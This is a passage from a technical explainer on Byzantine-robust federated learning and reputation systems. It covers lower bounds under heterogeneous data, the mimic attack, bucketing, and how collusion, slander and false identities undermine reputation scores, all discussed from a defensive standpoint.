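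The server in this method keeps no history of any agent, so it has no reputation scores. It judges the gradients only by comparing them with one another, although it could use its own trials to estimate a gradient and, like FLTrust, give no weight to any agent's gradient that points the opposite way. The majority filter works here because every agent learns the same task, so honest gradients differ only by chance.

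In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan and Fan (2024) removed the trusted server, a single point of failure. They report that agents still learn faster as more join the network, and that the method withstood several kinds of attack on standard tasks.

### When honest participants have different data

All these guarantees are weaker when honest participants learn from different data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe a server that can't tell whether an update very unlike the rest is an attack or comes from rare and valuable data, the same difficulty as in Hairi and colleagues' example of five agents. Karimireddy and colleagues calculate how much the uncertainty costs. For any learning method, there are cases in which

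E[f(output) − f*] ≥ Ω(δζ²/μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the average loss of the honest participants, and f* is the lowest value it can take. The left side is therefore how far the learned model falls short of the best one.
- E takes the average over any random choices that the method makes.
- δ is the largest share of participants that may be Byzantine.
- ζ² measures how much honest participants differ. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the average gradient of all of them.
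- μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.
- Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor".

Suppose ten participants have to agree on a number x, and at most one is Byzantine, so δ = 0.1. Each participant's loss is half the squared distance between x and the number that suits its data, so μ = 1. Nine participants ask for 0 and one asks for 10. The best x is 1 if the tenth is honest and 0 if it is lying. The safest choice is 0.5, because the honest participants' average loss is then 0.125 above its minimum in either case, and any other choice does worse in one of them.

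In this example ζ² is 9, so δζ²/μ is 0.9, and the shortfall is about a seventh of that. If the tenth participant wanted 20, ζ² would be 36 and the shortfall 0.5, both four times as large. The bound falls to zero if the honest participants don't differ or if no participant could be lying, but longer training doesn't reduce it.

An attacker can exploit these differences using only genuine updates. In the mimic attack, Byzantine participants all copy one honest participant, so checking each update separately gives no grounds for rejecting the copies. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, who learned to recognise handwritten digits. In the harder setting, each honest participant had only some of the digits. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model.

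| Rule for combining updates | Same data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Like the two rules above, it favours updates that look typical, and six identical updates look typical. The plain average did best, although it has no protection against cruder attacks. It gave the copied participant 24% of the weight instead of a fair share of 5%, but still used everyone else's data. Rules that favour typical updates can fail even without an attacker. When some digits were much rarer than others, the median reached 80% accuracy and the plain average 99%.

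Bucketing, the proposed remedy, shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. The averages differ less than the separate updates do, so the rule ignores fewer honest participants. But liars can affect a larger share of the groups than their share of the participants. If 25 updates are split into groups of two, with one left over, five liars make up 20% of the participants but can spoil five of the 13 groups, or 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences at all. In its tests, its own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, came closer to the average of the honest updates.

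The lower bound applies to the worst case. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that learning can reach the best model under a stricter condition, that the differences between honest gradients shrink to zero as the model approaches it. This happens when a single model can suit every honest participant, as large neural networks often can. An attacker then stands out more as training goes on.

The drones in the worked example don't meet this condition, because no pair of Q-values suits both a drone for which channel 1 is worth 10 and one for which it is worth 3. If their networks took position or jamming measurements as input, one set of weights could give the right values in both places. Including local conditions in the input therefore has a security benefit as well as a practical one when drones share parameters.

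The bound also assumes that the receiver has no information apart from what the participants send. A trusted sample can show whether an unusual value is honest. If the server in the example held ten trusted cases and the correct value for one of them was 10, it would have good reason to believe the tenth participant. But the sample has to represent all participants, and an agent's local experience covers only the conditions it has encountered. This limitation matters less for a drone that is only trying to improve its own performance than for a server that builds one model for everyone.

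### How reputation scores fail

A record of past behaviour adds evidence that a single update lacks, but attackers can manipulate it. Online markets, where strangers rate one another after each sale, provide examples of this manipulation. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) proposes a scoring system, designed with these attacks in mind, for software agents that trade on behalf of people.

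| Failure | What the attacker does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Praise by accomplices | Has others rate it highly | Rely more on one's own dealings, and limit the effect of ratings from a single buyer |
| Slander | Has others rate an honest rival badly | Rely more on one's own dealings |
| Cheating before the score catches up | Behaves well in small sales, then cheats in a large one | Change the score in proportion to the value of the sale |
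| Returning under a new name | Abandons a bad score and joins again | Start newcomers at the lowest score |

False praise and slander both work by distorting the ratings that agents get from others. In Gaur and Sharma's system, a buyer combines its own experience of a seller with other buyers' ratings, and gives its own experience more weight as that experience grows. Suppose a buyer's own score for a seller is 0.2, but accomplices have raised the shared score to 0.9. With equal weights, the seller gets 0.55. Once the buyer gives its own experience 90% of the weight, the seller gets 0.27. Accomplices can most easily fool newcomers, which have no experience of their own. The Xiamen drones avoid false ratings by using only their own checks, but each drone then has to assess every neighbour itself, and it still needs identity authentication to stop an attacker from sending false messages as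 an honest drone.

The third failure comes from counting every sale equally. A seller that makes 20 honest sales of $5 and then cheats a buyer out of $500 has 20 good marks and one bad one. Weighted by value, its record is $100 good and $500 bad. For learning agents, the equivalent of a small sale is a message containing only what the receiver already knows. An attacker can earn a good reputation with such messages without giving anything up. A scheme could therefore raise a neighbour's score only in proportion to how much its message could have changed the receiver's decision. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* also describes an older system in which sellers must stake some of their trust units on every sale and lose them if the buyer is dissatisfied.

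Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker can defeat any method based on past records by behaving well until the last few rounds of training, leaving no rounds in which to lower its score or repair the model. UBAR, Zeno and FLTrust avoid this, as the drones' check does, by evaluating every message on its content. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to evade* that a learned attack using 20% of the participants held a digit-recognition model to 26.64% accuracy despite a reputation defence, compared with 92.71% under static attacks and 89.82% under adaptive attacks.

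A cheat benefits from taking a new name whenever newcomers start with a better score than known cheats, as they did in the worked example. In Gaur and Sharma's system, newcomers start at zero, and a buyer permanently stops dealing with any newcomer that cheats before building up a score. To give honest newcomers a chance, buyers choose new sellers at random, often at first and less often later.

This removes the advantage of taking a new name, but only part of the advantage of having many. If one honest agent and nine false names join at the same time, the false names get nine tenths of the random trials. The market therefore also has to limit the number of names, which is the purpose of the keys and radio fingerprints described earlier.
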